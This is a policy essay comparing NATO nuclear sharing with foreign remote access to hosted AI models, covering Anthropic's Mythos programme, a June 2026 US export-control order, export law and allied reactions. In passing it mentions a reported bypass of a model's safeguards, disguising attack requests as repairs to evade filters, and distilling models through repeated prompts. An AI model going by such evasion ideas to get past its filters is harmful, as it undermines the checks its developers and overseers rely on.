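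This argument would limit NATO's ability to expand nuclear sharing. An exception for old arrangements might let the United States replace old bombs with new ones in Italy, but it would be hard to extend to Poland or the Baltic states. It would not help Japan or South Korea either, both of which have shown strong interest in nuclear sharing with the United States, according to Hood. If NATO instead relies on the general meaning of "transfer", it can expand the practice, but so can Russia, and so could China if it ever gave up its opposition to weapons abroad.

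A government that defended remote access to AI models would face a similar choice. If it argued that use without possession is never a transfer, its rivals could use the same argument to offer their own models to their own allies. If it instead claimed an exception only for partnerships that existed when states agreed on a ban, it could not add new partners.

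## What a foreign user gets from a hosted AI model

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that finds software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The programme, called Project Glasswing, lets members repair their systems before attackers find the same flaws. One example in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic kept the model from the general public because it can also write attacks that exploit such flaws. Members abroad use Mythos without holding its weights, which makes Glasswing a good case to compare with nuclear sharing.

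### Who got access, and on what terms

The first members of Project Glasswing were about 50 organisations, mostly American companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, including providers of power, water and healthcare. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

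Anthropic declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* listed 14 of the countries due to get the model, citing a person familiar with the matter. The list includes Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, four of the five countries that store American nuclear bombs, but not Turkey, the fifth. It also includes India, which never joined the NPT. The reported members include Samsung, the payments network Swift and NATO itself. The telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

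Some of these reports were premature. The Financial Times listed the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those with access, but ENISA was still negotiating with Anthropic. The two sides had to agree on a framework for "secure access" to the model, Agence Europe reported. They were also discussing how much access the American company would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, a European Commission spokesman confirmed in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Anthropic had at first offered that version only to American organisations while it coordinated wider access with the US government, tbreak reported.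 NATO's access may also have come later than the first reports suggested.

Members may use the model for defensive work, which includes attacking their own systems to test them. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free use. After that, the first version cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $125 per million returned. The November version costs less than a third as much, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The June members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

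In October Anthropic announced that existing members would move to the top tier of a larger scheme, whose rules appear in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest tier covers defensive work and accepts individuals. The middle tier, for up to 75 people in an organisation, also covers authorised attacks on computer systems and writing attack tools. The top tier allows up to 25 people to attack critical systems, such as power grids or transfers between banks, with the operator's permission. The rules do not reserve any tier for Americans, and a government's own testing team can apply. But Anthropic reviews each application for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government", so a new foreign applicant for that tier needs to satisfy both.

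### One request from start to finish

Suppose that an engineer at a Belgian payments company wants to know whether its login software has flaws.

1. The company applies for an account, and Anthropic decides whether to admit it. Anthropic checks the business's registration and the identity of the person applying. The company's administrator then chooses which colleagues may use the model. In June 2026 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The current procedure verifies the applicant but apparently not every colleague.

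2. The engineer writes a prompt, which might contain the login code and a request to find ways past it. The user decides what to ask, within Anthropic's rules. These ban extortion, election interference and physical damage, among other things. Work on a client's software needs separate approval.

3. Filters check the request. They are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that look for signs of misuse. Anthropic also sells a public version of the model, Claude Fable, with stricter filters. When Anthropic launched it in June, the filters passed hacking requests to a weaker model. Mythos users face fewer blocks, depending on their tier. Anthropic decides in advance what the filters will stop, and the model itself may also refuse.

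4. Servers run the model and produce the answer, one fragment at a time. Anthropic offers the model directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so another American company may be running the machines. The engineer never receives the weights.

5. The answer arrives in Belgium. It may describe a flaw, suggest a repair or include a working attack that proves the flaw is real. The payments company decides what to do with it. If the model is working as an agent, it can run a test, read the result and choose its next step, so one instruction from the engineer may lead to hundreds of exchanges with the server.

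6. Anthropic keeps the prompt and the answer for 30 days by default. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and employees may review what they flag. Some customers have an exemption. Anthropic is also preparing an option that keeps these records on the customer's own infrastructure and runs the automated checks there. The weights would stay where they are.

7. Access continues until someone ends it. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The American government can also order a suspension. It did so in June, and the order covered cyber defenders at foreign partners until Washington lifted it less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

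The payments company also exposes its source code to the supplier, along with answers that describe the code's weaknesses. The supplier, an American company, may hold this record of unrepaired flaws in a Belgian payment system for up to 30 days. Such concerns may explain why ENISA's terms took so long to settle. Nuclear sharing has no close equivalent, since a bomb stored in an ally's vault does not collect information about that ally's defences.

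### Who holds which power

The supplier has custody of the weights, either itself or through a cloud company. The user directs each task by choosing the software, the question and the moment. Either can prevent a task, the user by not asking and the supplier through its filters. The user's government could also forbid its companies to use the model. The supplier can cut off access altogether, and the American government can order it to do so.

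Refusing a task is different from suspending access. A filter can block a request to attack a power grid and still allow a request to repair one. But a user may get past the filter by disguising an attack as a repair. Suspending access avoids the need to tell the two apart, but it also stops the user's legitimate work.

Compared with nuclear sharing, Hayashi's two keys have changed hands. The foreign user decides on use, and the American supplier has the veto.

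Some foreign users get less than the engineer does. Under the verification scheme, a security firm can use Mythos on behalf of a customer, who receives a report but never prompts the model. That customer is much like a NATO member that relies on American nuclear weapons for protection but neither stores nor carries them. Since August, companies with an enterprise subscription have also been able to run Mythos through a scanning product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. They supply the code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs, so they choose what to scan but have less control over how it is done.

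### Weights in a European data centre

The parallel to stationing is closer when the supplier puts a copy of the weights in the user state and runs the model there. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models, which Europeans use every day on machines that Microsoft runs. A customer can choose to have its requests processed only in Sweden or France, for example. A model can run only where its weights are, so the data centres in those countries must contain a copy.

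In 2025 European governments began to worry that a quarrel with Washington could interrupt such services. Microsoft responded that April with its European Digital Commitments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence institute RUSI, recounts that the company promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European operations. The promise offers some protection, but Microsoft could lose the case, or the service could stop while the court considers it.

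Encryption makes it safer for a supplier to keep weights abroad. The supplier can encrypt them on disk and hold the key elsewhere, so a thief who steals the disks can't read them. But the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, and on an ordinary server someone who controls the machine could copy them from its memory. Newer chips reduce this risk with confidential computing. The chip keeps the machine's operator from reading its working memory, and it must prove which software it is running before a remote server sends it the key.

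Encrypted model weights hosted abroad are rather like a B61-12 bomb with a coded lock, because the United States holds the means of unlocking both. Unlike the bomb, which stays locked until a war, a model in daily use is unlocked all the time. Customers can have encryption keys too, but these protect their own data and do not decrypt the weights.

A government that seized the building would probably gain little if the encryption worked. Cutting the power would erase the decrypted copy from memory, and the supplier could refuse to send the key again. But if someone copied the weights, the loss could be harder to contain than the theft of a bomb. The thief could duplicate the file without limit, and the supplier might not notice, because the original would still be there.

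American troops guard the nuclear bombs in Belgium, whereas a data centre in Sweden is staffed largely by local residents. In June 2025 Microsoft promised that staff living in Europe would approve and monitor its engineers' remote access to European customers' systems. This makes it harder for an engineer in the United States to read a ministry's files unobserved, but it does less to keep the service running in a dispute, because new models and software updates still come from American companies.

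A German project would give local staff a larger role. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public bodies. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud is due to provide it from German data centres, using Microsoft's technology. A German company would have physical custody of the machines, as if Belgian soldiers guarded the vaults at Kleine Brogel. How much power that gives Germany depends on who holds the encryption keys to the model's weights.

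A data centre is subject to the law of the country it is in, so a Swedish court can order a search of one in Sweden. But if an American company runs the data centre, the company is still subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data the company controls, wherever the data is stored. Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

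The June 2026 order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", in the wording RUSI quotes. Keeping the weights in Europe would therefore not have protected users. A Belgian would have lost access even to weights stored in Belgium.

A state that hosts a foreign AI model is in a weaker position than Turkey, which can make the nuclear bombs at Incirlik hard to remove. The model's supplier can delete the weights over the network in minutes, unless the host government cuts the connection first. Neither Turkey nor the host state can use the bombs or weights on its soil without codes or keys from the supplier.

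### The bomb and the model, stage by stage

None of the nuclear lawyers or AI researchers cited so far makes this comparison, so it rests on the facts of the two cases and is open to dispute.

| Stage | Bomb at Kleine Brogel | Mythos, used from Belgium | Model in a European data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | In Belgium, under American guard | On servers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs | In Europe, on servers that an American company runs |
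| Peacetime | Belgian crews train without live weapons | The user directs the model from the first day | The user directs the model from the first day |
| Approval of a particular use | NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the American president | Automatic filters | Automatic filters |
| What the user receives | An armed bomb | Text and computer code | Text and computer code |
| After use | The bomb is gone | The user keeps the output and can ask again | The user keeps the output and can ask again |
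| Withdrawal by the supplier | American aircraft collect the bomb | The supplier closes the account | The supplier closes the account or deletes the weights |

Unlike a bomb, which can be used only once, a model can answer the same user repeatedly, limited mainly by price and computing capacity. In the first two months of Project Glasswing, members found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. At that scale, the supplier cannot approve each use as NATO would approve a nuclear mission, so it relies on filters and reviews only some of the records afterwards.

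Foreign users also keep a model's output after they lose access to the model. If Anthropic closed the Belgian company's account, the login software would stay repaired and the engineer would still have the list of flaws. The company would lose only future help, whereas a host country loses the whole capability if the United States takes its bombs home. Losing future help can still be serious, because programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, and attackers may have models of their own.

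A model's outputs can themselves be dangerous. The upper tiers of the verification scheme allow users to develop working attacks, and an attack program is more like a weapon than the model that wrote it is. The weights stay with the supplier, but the user receives the program and can keep it, copy it or pass it on. In this respect the supplier is more like a foreign arms workshop filling orders than the guard of a vault. The comparison has limits, since most attack programs stop working once the software's owner fixes the flaw they exploit, and none is nearly as destructive as a B61-12.

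Users can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without its developers having access to the stronger model's weights. Nuclear sharing differs in this respect, because dropping an American bomb would not bring a Belgian pilot any closer to knowing how to build one. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill its models and uses filters to detect them.

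The last difference is that governments run nuclear sharing, while in Project Glasswing the supplier is a private company and the user often is too. The Belgian government may therefore have no part in an arrangement that protects Belgian payments. NATO allies have seats in the Nuclear Planning Group, but user states have no committee in which to discuss what the filters should block. RUSI criticises AI companies for setting their access tiers ad hoc and asks what recourse excluded parties have.

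The company can be a second obstacle for a user state. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access to Mythos, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing. Anthropic declined, citing short notice. ENISA got access five months after Mythos was announced, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But companies also compete for foreign customers. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it. Unlike a NATO ally that wants to share American bombs, a state that wants an American model can try several suppliers, although all of them must obey the US government.

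## The June 2026 order cutting foreign access to two AI models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. A guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order lasted eighteen days and relied on the disputed idea that letting a foreign national use a model counts as exporting it.

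### From the first letter to the withdrawal

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

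Officials told reporters more than was in the letter to the company. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that, according to one official, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. A more immediate cause was an American company's warning to senior officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

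A weakness in Fable's safeguards does not explain why the order also covered Mythos, whose approved users already had fewer restrictions. If the government wanted to harden its own systems first, that explains why the order covered both models. But if the aim was to cut off everyone's access, the order may have targeted foreign users mainly because export law gives the Commerce Department power over dealings with foreigners but little over an American company's dealings with Americans.

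Anthropic obeyed the order and objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the reported weakness narrow. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody will get past, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter contained no findings that outsiders could use to check its defence.

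Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported this speculation and said the department could end it by explaining what threat it saw.

More than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, and asked for answers by 26 June. Their questions included whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

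On that day Lutnick partly relented, issuing a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that an annex listed the partners and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A Belgian engineer could therefore apparently return to Mythos at an American power company but not at a Belgian one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to its own short list of government-approved partners.

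Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public | Open to selected organisations |
| 12 to 26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Off for all customers | Open to the listed partners, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Returning, with stricter filters | Returning, with no licence needed for foreign users |

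The new filters on Fable blocked more security work and for a while sent some ordinary programming requests to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release, information about misuse, and resources for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The timing fits the official's early remark about a few weeks of hardening at least as well as it fits a repair to Fable.

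### The legal basis

According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control the export of an item, its re-export, and its transfer within a foreign country. An item can be a physical product, software or technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

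Exporters can usually check those rules to see whether they need a licence. BIS can also privately notify a single company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security, BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment about specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic had the same form but applied to all foreigners worldwide.

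Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But Canada and Belgium are not countries of concern. A hostile intelligence service could open an account through a front company in Brussels, which would be a reason to check foreign customers carefully, but that risk hardly justifies barring every Canadian on Anthropic's staff.

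The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it does not depend on a list of hostile countries. However, the four House members pointed out that the Act requires the government to consult across agencies and give public notice before it identifies a technology as emerging, and they asked whether the department had done either.

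Both provisions concern which items the government may control and why, so neither settles whether Anthropic was exporting anything. If the order was valid, an engineer in Belgium who sends Mythos a question and reads the answer has used a controlled item, but the item itself has stayed on a server.

### Whether using a model is an export

According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter defined the forbidden exports as "sending or taking" the model out of the United States, or "release of the model" to a foreign national, even on American soil. American law calls the second a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Belgian colleague, the law treats that as an export to Belgium.

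The essay argues that using Fable is neither, because a user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. On this view, the order's legal basis was strongest for the few foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights and weakest for the millions of people who only send prompts.

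BIS itself had given similar advice for years, in three published opinions that answered questions from companies:

- In January 2009 a company asked about renting out computing power over a network. BIS (2009) advised that this service is not subject to the regulations. DeButts (2014), a lawyer's summary of the series, adds the condition that the provider must not actually export controlled software or technology.
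- In 2011 the question was about foreign technicians on a cloud provider's staff. BIS saw no problem, because the provider was not the exporter, according to Burns (2013).
- In November 2014 BIS (2014) considered online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's servers and never download it. It again found no export.

The 2014 opinion comes closest to covering a hosted model, because it concerned the use of software and not just the rental of machines. Its reasoning applies almost word for word to the Belgian engineer. BIS can change its position, and in 2014 it was writing about ordinary software and did not consider programs that can write attacks. But all three opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and many companies had relied on them in their planning.

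The department's best reply is that distillation can extract much of a model's knowledge through repeated questions, so using the model starts to look like receiving part of it. In response, the Harvard essay draws an analogy to software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The analogy is useful for foreigners in the United States but not for users abroad, because sending object code abroad has long counted as an export, as the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. For users abroad, the stronger argument is that Anthropic doesn't send them any of the model's code.

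Distillation also takes a very large number of prompts. The risk of it might justify treating an account that sends millions of prompts as a leak, but it is a poor reason to treat one prompt from a Canadian lawyer as one.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom the Harvard essay discusses, offers a different theory, that the export may be the model's answer rather than the model itself. If Mythos writes a working attack program for a foreign user, that user receives something, and some answers might count as controlled technology. This theory matches what seems to have worried officials, and it avoids having to explain how a file that never moves can be exported. But Lutnick's letter did not mention answers. It required a licence for the models themselves, which also stopped answers about tax law or cooking.

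The essay also suggests that the regulations might not cover Fable, because they exclude software that its owner has widely disseminated, and Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people by Anthropic's count. But this is hard to reconcile with the main argument, that using a model is not the same as receiving it. If that is right, those people received only answers, and Anthropic never disseminated the software.

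### The bill in Congress

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS the power that Lutnick claimed to have already. The Remote Access Security Act passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It would let the government control "remote access" as well as export, re-export and in-country transfer. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to a controlled item located elsewhere. The commerce secretary would first have to find that the item's use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

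Michael Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). If he was right, the June order had no legal basis for restricting people who only used the models. The bill's Senate sponsors said, more cautiously, that the 2018 Act does not *explicitly* address remote access, according to Sen. McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). This leaves room to argue that the 2018 Act covers it anyway, and legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove a doubt. Still, the bill, the three opinions and the department's own practice all suggested that the 2018 Act does not cover remote access.

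Most of the House debate was about Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, not about people who use American models. The Senate version is worded more narrowly and covers only rented computing infrastructure, so it might not cover a hosted model at all. The research institute IAPS criticises this limit in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The Senate had not voted by 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

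### The lawsuit and the rules since

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the federal government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and that no category of controlled items covers models in the cloud. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

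The case would have tested whether using a model counts as an export, but Legion dropped it in July after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but she was right that the withdrawal left the legal question unresolved. Lutnick lifted the controls because BIS had reassessed the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, and he did not concede that the department had lacked the power to impose them.

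BIS turned to remote access again with a rule on chips that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring controls on remote use closer to those on physical shipment. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The licence covers the shipment of the chips, and the remote customer matters only as part of their end use. This method is more cautious than the June letter's, and it suggests that BIS prefers not to rely on the claim that use alone is an export. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

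The same rule removed the regulations' special category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Weights are the one part of a model that a company can clearly ship abroad, and by December 2026 the regulations had no separate category for them. BIS could still send another developer a letter like the one in June. Such letters are private, so the public might learn of one only when a model stopped working.

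### Exporting a model and transferring a bomb

The American government seems to have taken opposite positions on two kinds of sharing. It holds that allies who store American bombs and train to drop them have received nothing, but in June 2026 it held that a foreigner who typed a question into Fable had received an export. No source cited here compares these positions.

The contrast is weaker than it first looks, because NATO allies do not use the bombs in peacetime, and the American answers of 1967 imply that a transfer happens when an allied pilot takes over a bomb in a war. In both cases, the US government found that something had passed to a foreign user at about the moment when that user could use it. Nuclear sharing is not a clear example of use without possession, because a pilot who can drop a bomb is also carrying it.

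The two bodies of law also differ in that the government can license exports case by case, whereas Article I of the NPT forbids every transfer. Washington therefore gains choices by defining "export" broadly but would lose them by defining "transfer" broadly. It can define the first broadly and the second narrowly without contradicting itself, although in each case it chose the definition that left it freer to act.

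Domestic export law also relies on legal fictions. Under the deemed export rule, a conversation with a Belgian national in a California office can count as an export to Belgium, because the knowledge might travel. Similarly, "in-country transfer" in Lutnick's letter is a term of art for a change in who uses an item, or for what, within one foreign country. It should not be read as an American opinion on what "transfer" means in a treaty. The rules of treaty interpretation would also give it little weight, because one government's reading of its own statute is not practice in applying the NPT.

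The three opinions that BIS issued from 2009 to 2014 are a better American parallel to the nuclear position. Under them, there was no export as long as the provider kept the software, much as under the 1967 answers there was no transfer as long as the United States kept the bombs. The June order broke with that approach for eighteen days, and no court approved it. A state arguing that remote use is a transfer could quote Lutnick's letter to embarrass the United States, but it would have to explain why the letter should outweigh those opinions.

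### Emergencies that give and emergencies that take away

Under NATO's nuclear sharing plan, an ally receives the weapon only in an emergency, whereas in June 2026 foreign users lost access they already had to the two AI models because of an emergency.

This reversal is partly due to the different kinds of danger. NATO's plan assumes a war against a common enemy, in which the United States wants allied pilots to take part. The June emergency concerned the model itself and what hostile users might do with it, so each additional user looked like a risk. But in a war where an enemy was attacking European power grids with AI-written programs, Washington might well give allied defenders more access than before.

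The comparison is also between a plan and something that happened, since no ally has ever received an American bomb in a war. The American review in 2019 of plans to evacuate the bombs from Turkey is closer to June 2026 than the wartime handover is, because it too was about withdrawal. But withdrawing the bombs would have been harder. Evacuating them from the Incirlik base would have needed some Turkish cooperation, whereas Anthropic cut off every customer within hours of receiving a letter.

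For a user state, the June order is worrying because it shows that access could end when it is most needed. The executives who wrote to Lutnick complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", and allied governments found that their access could end without consultation. A longer suspension during a wave of attacks would do much more harm. A ministry that plans to rely on a foreign model in a crisis has to allow for the possibility that the supplier state may want the model for itself at the same time.

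The June order was aimed at foreigners, but it also affected American banks, software firms and security teams because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Their pressure for repeal restrained Washington. By contrast, withdrawing American nuclear bombs from Belgium would not disarm any American unit. As AI companies get better at verifying who their users are, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have much less reason to complain.

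## Whether shared access keeps allies from building their own

The main policy argument for nuclear sharing is that an ally with access to American bombs has less reason to build its own. The same argument can be made for AI, because a government that can use the best American models over a network may see no point in spending billions to build a rival. In either case, the ally has to trust the supplier to keep its promise, and since 2025 allies have had new reasons to doubt the United States on both bombs and models.

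### The bargain with West Germany

Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, describes a bargain that the United States has offered its allies for about seventy years, in which it promises to defend them with its nuclear weapons and they promise not to acquire any. West Germany is a hard test of this bargain. It had the industry to build a bomb and faced Soviet forces across its border, but it never built one.

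West Germany's nuclear restraint developed in stages. In 1954, under the agreements that brought the country into NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. This did not rule out making them elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 West German ministers negotiated with France and Italy about developing them together. Charles de Gaulle ended that project when he returned to power in France in 1958. Meanwhile, NATO had agreed to store American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war, and West German units began training for that role. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

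The best evidence for the bargain is West Germany's statement when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government said it assumed NATO would continue to ensure its security, openly tying its restraint to the alliance. It also accepted the treaty after Washington had dropped the proposed multilateral nuclear force but kept the existing sharing arrangements, so those arrangements may have been enough to keep West Germany from seeking its own weapons.

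West Germany had reasons besides nuclear sharing not to build its own bomb. American troops were defending it, and it risked losing them if it built a bomb against Washington's wishes. It also risked a crisis with Moscow. De Gaulle, rather than an American offer, stopped its joint nuclear project with France and Italy.

Other countries' histories make it harder to credit nuclear sharing in particular with keeping allies from building their own weapons. Chevreuil lists West Germany with Japan and Sweden as advanced states that the United States kept from building weapons by combining protection with help on civilian nuclear energy. Neither Japan nor Sweden was in NATO or trained pilots to drop American bombs. France was in NATO and tested its own bomb in 1960. South Korea had American nuclear weapons on its territory when it began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, after the United States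 had withdrawn some of its troops. It gave the programme up under American pressure.

Nuclear sharing probably helped West German politicians defend nuclear restraint at home, but the evidence does not show that it caused the restraint. The American security guarantee as a whole, and the fear of losing it, explain more of the restraint than sharing does.

That guarantee now looks less certain. Chevreuil interviewed 42 specialists at American think tanks and universities about "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington might let some allies build nuclear weapons or even help them. Half described the outlook as negative, 15 said that the idea was gaining ground or that views were mixed, and four were openly positive. The interviews measure expert opinion, not policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official who once argued for putting the balance of power ahead of non-proliferation in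 some cases, now says the United States would "strenuously oppose" friendly proliferation. But the discussion can still worry allies, and Poland, Germany and the Nordic countries have all had public debates about nuclear weapons.

South Korea's recent experience is more encouraging for the supplier. In 2023 its president spoke publicly about the country's ability to build a bomb. The Washington Declaration that April gave the country a larger part in American nuclear planning but no weapons on its soil, and the debate subsided, though it did not end.

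### What governments said in June 2026

The American order of 12 June, which cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was a similar test of trust for AI. Two days later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," but added that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

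The European Commission was more critical. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. China Daily (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk".

Other ideas followed quickly. President Macron called for a joint French and Indian AI effort, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described a proposal in the Indian debate for a fund of $5 billion a year. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Virkkunen suggesting that the EU try to attract Anthropic. The Decoder's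 *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called that unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration would probably retaliate.

On 17 June the G7 proposed to the heads of AI companies a "trusted partnership" for sharing frontier models (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). Three days after warning against over-reliance, he was still looking for a way to keep American access.

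### Plans older than the order

Much of the money that governments mentioned in June was already in their plans.

The EU published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June. It aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission had not decided who would pay (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). One of its two main bills, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

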